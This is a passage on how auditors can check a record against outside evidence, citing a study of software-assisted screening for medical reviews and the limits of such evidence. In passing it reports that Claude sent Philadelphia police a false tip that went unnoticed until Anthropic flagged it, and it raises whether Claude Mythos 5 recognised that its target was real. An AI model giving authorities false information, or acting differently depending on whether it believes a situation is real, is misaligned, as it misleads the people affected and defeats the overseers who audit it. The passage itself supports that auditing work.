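Checking other sources can also recover what a reader missed. *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening* examined medical reviews in which software helped select studies. The process wrongly excluded 17 studies, and the researchers found 10 of them by searching cited references.

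Outside evidence covers only part of what an auditor wants to know. Some questions, such as whether Claude Mythos 5 recognised that its target was real, concern reasoning that leaves little trace outside the transcript. Outside evidence can also be false, as Wirecard's later trustee confirmations were. Somebody also has to know where to look for it. The Philadelphia police did not notice Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them about it.
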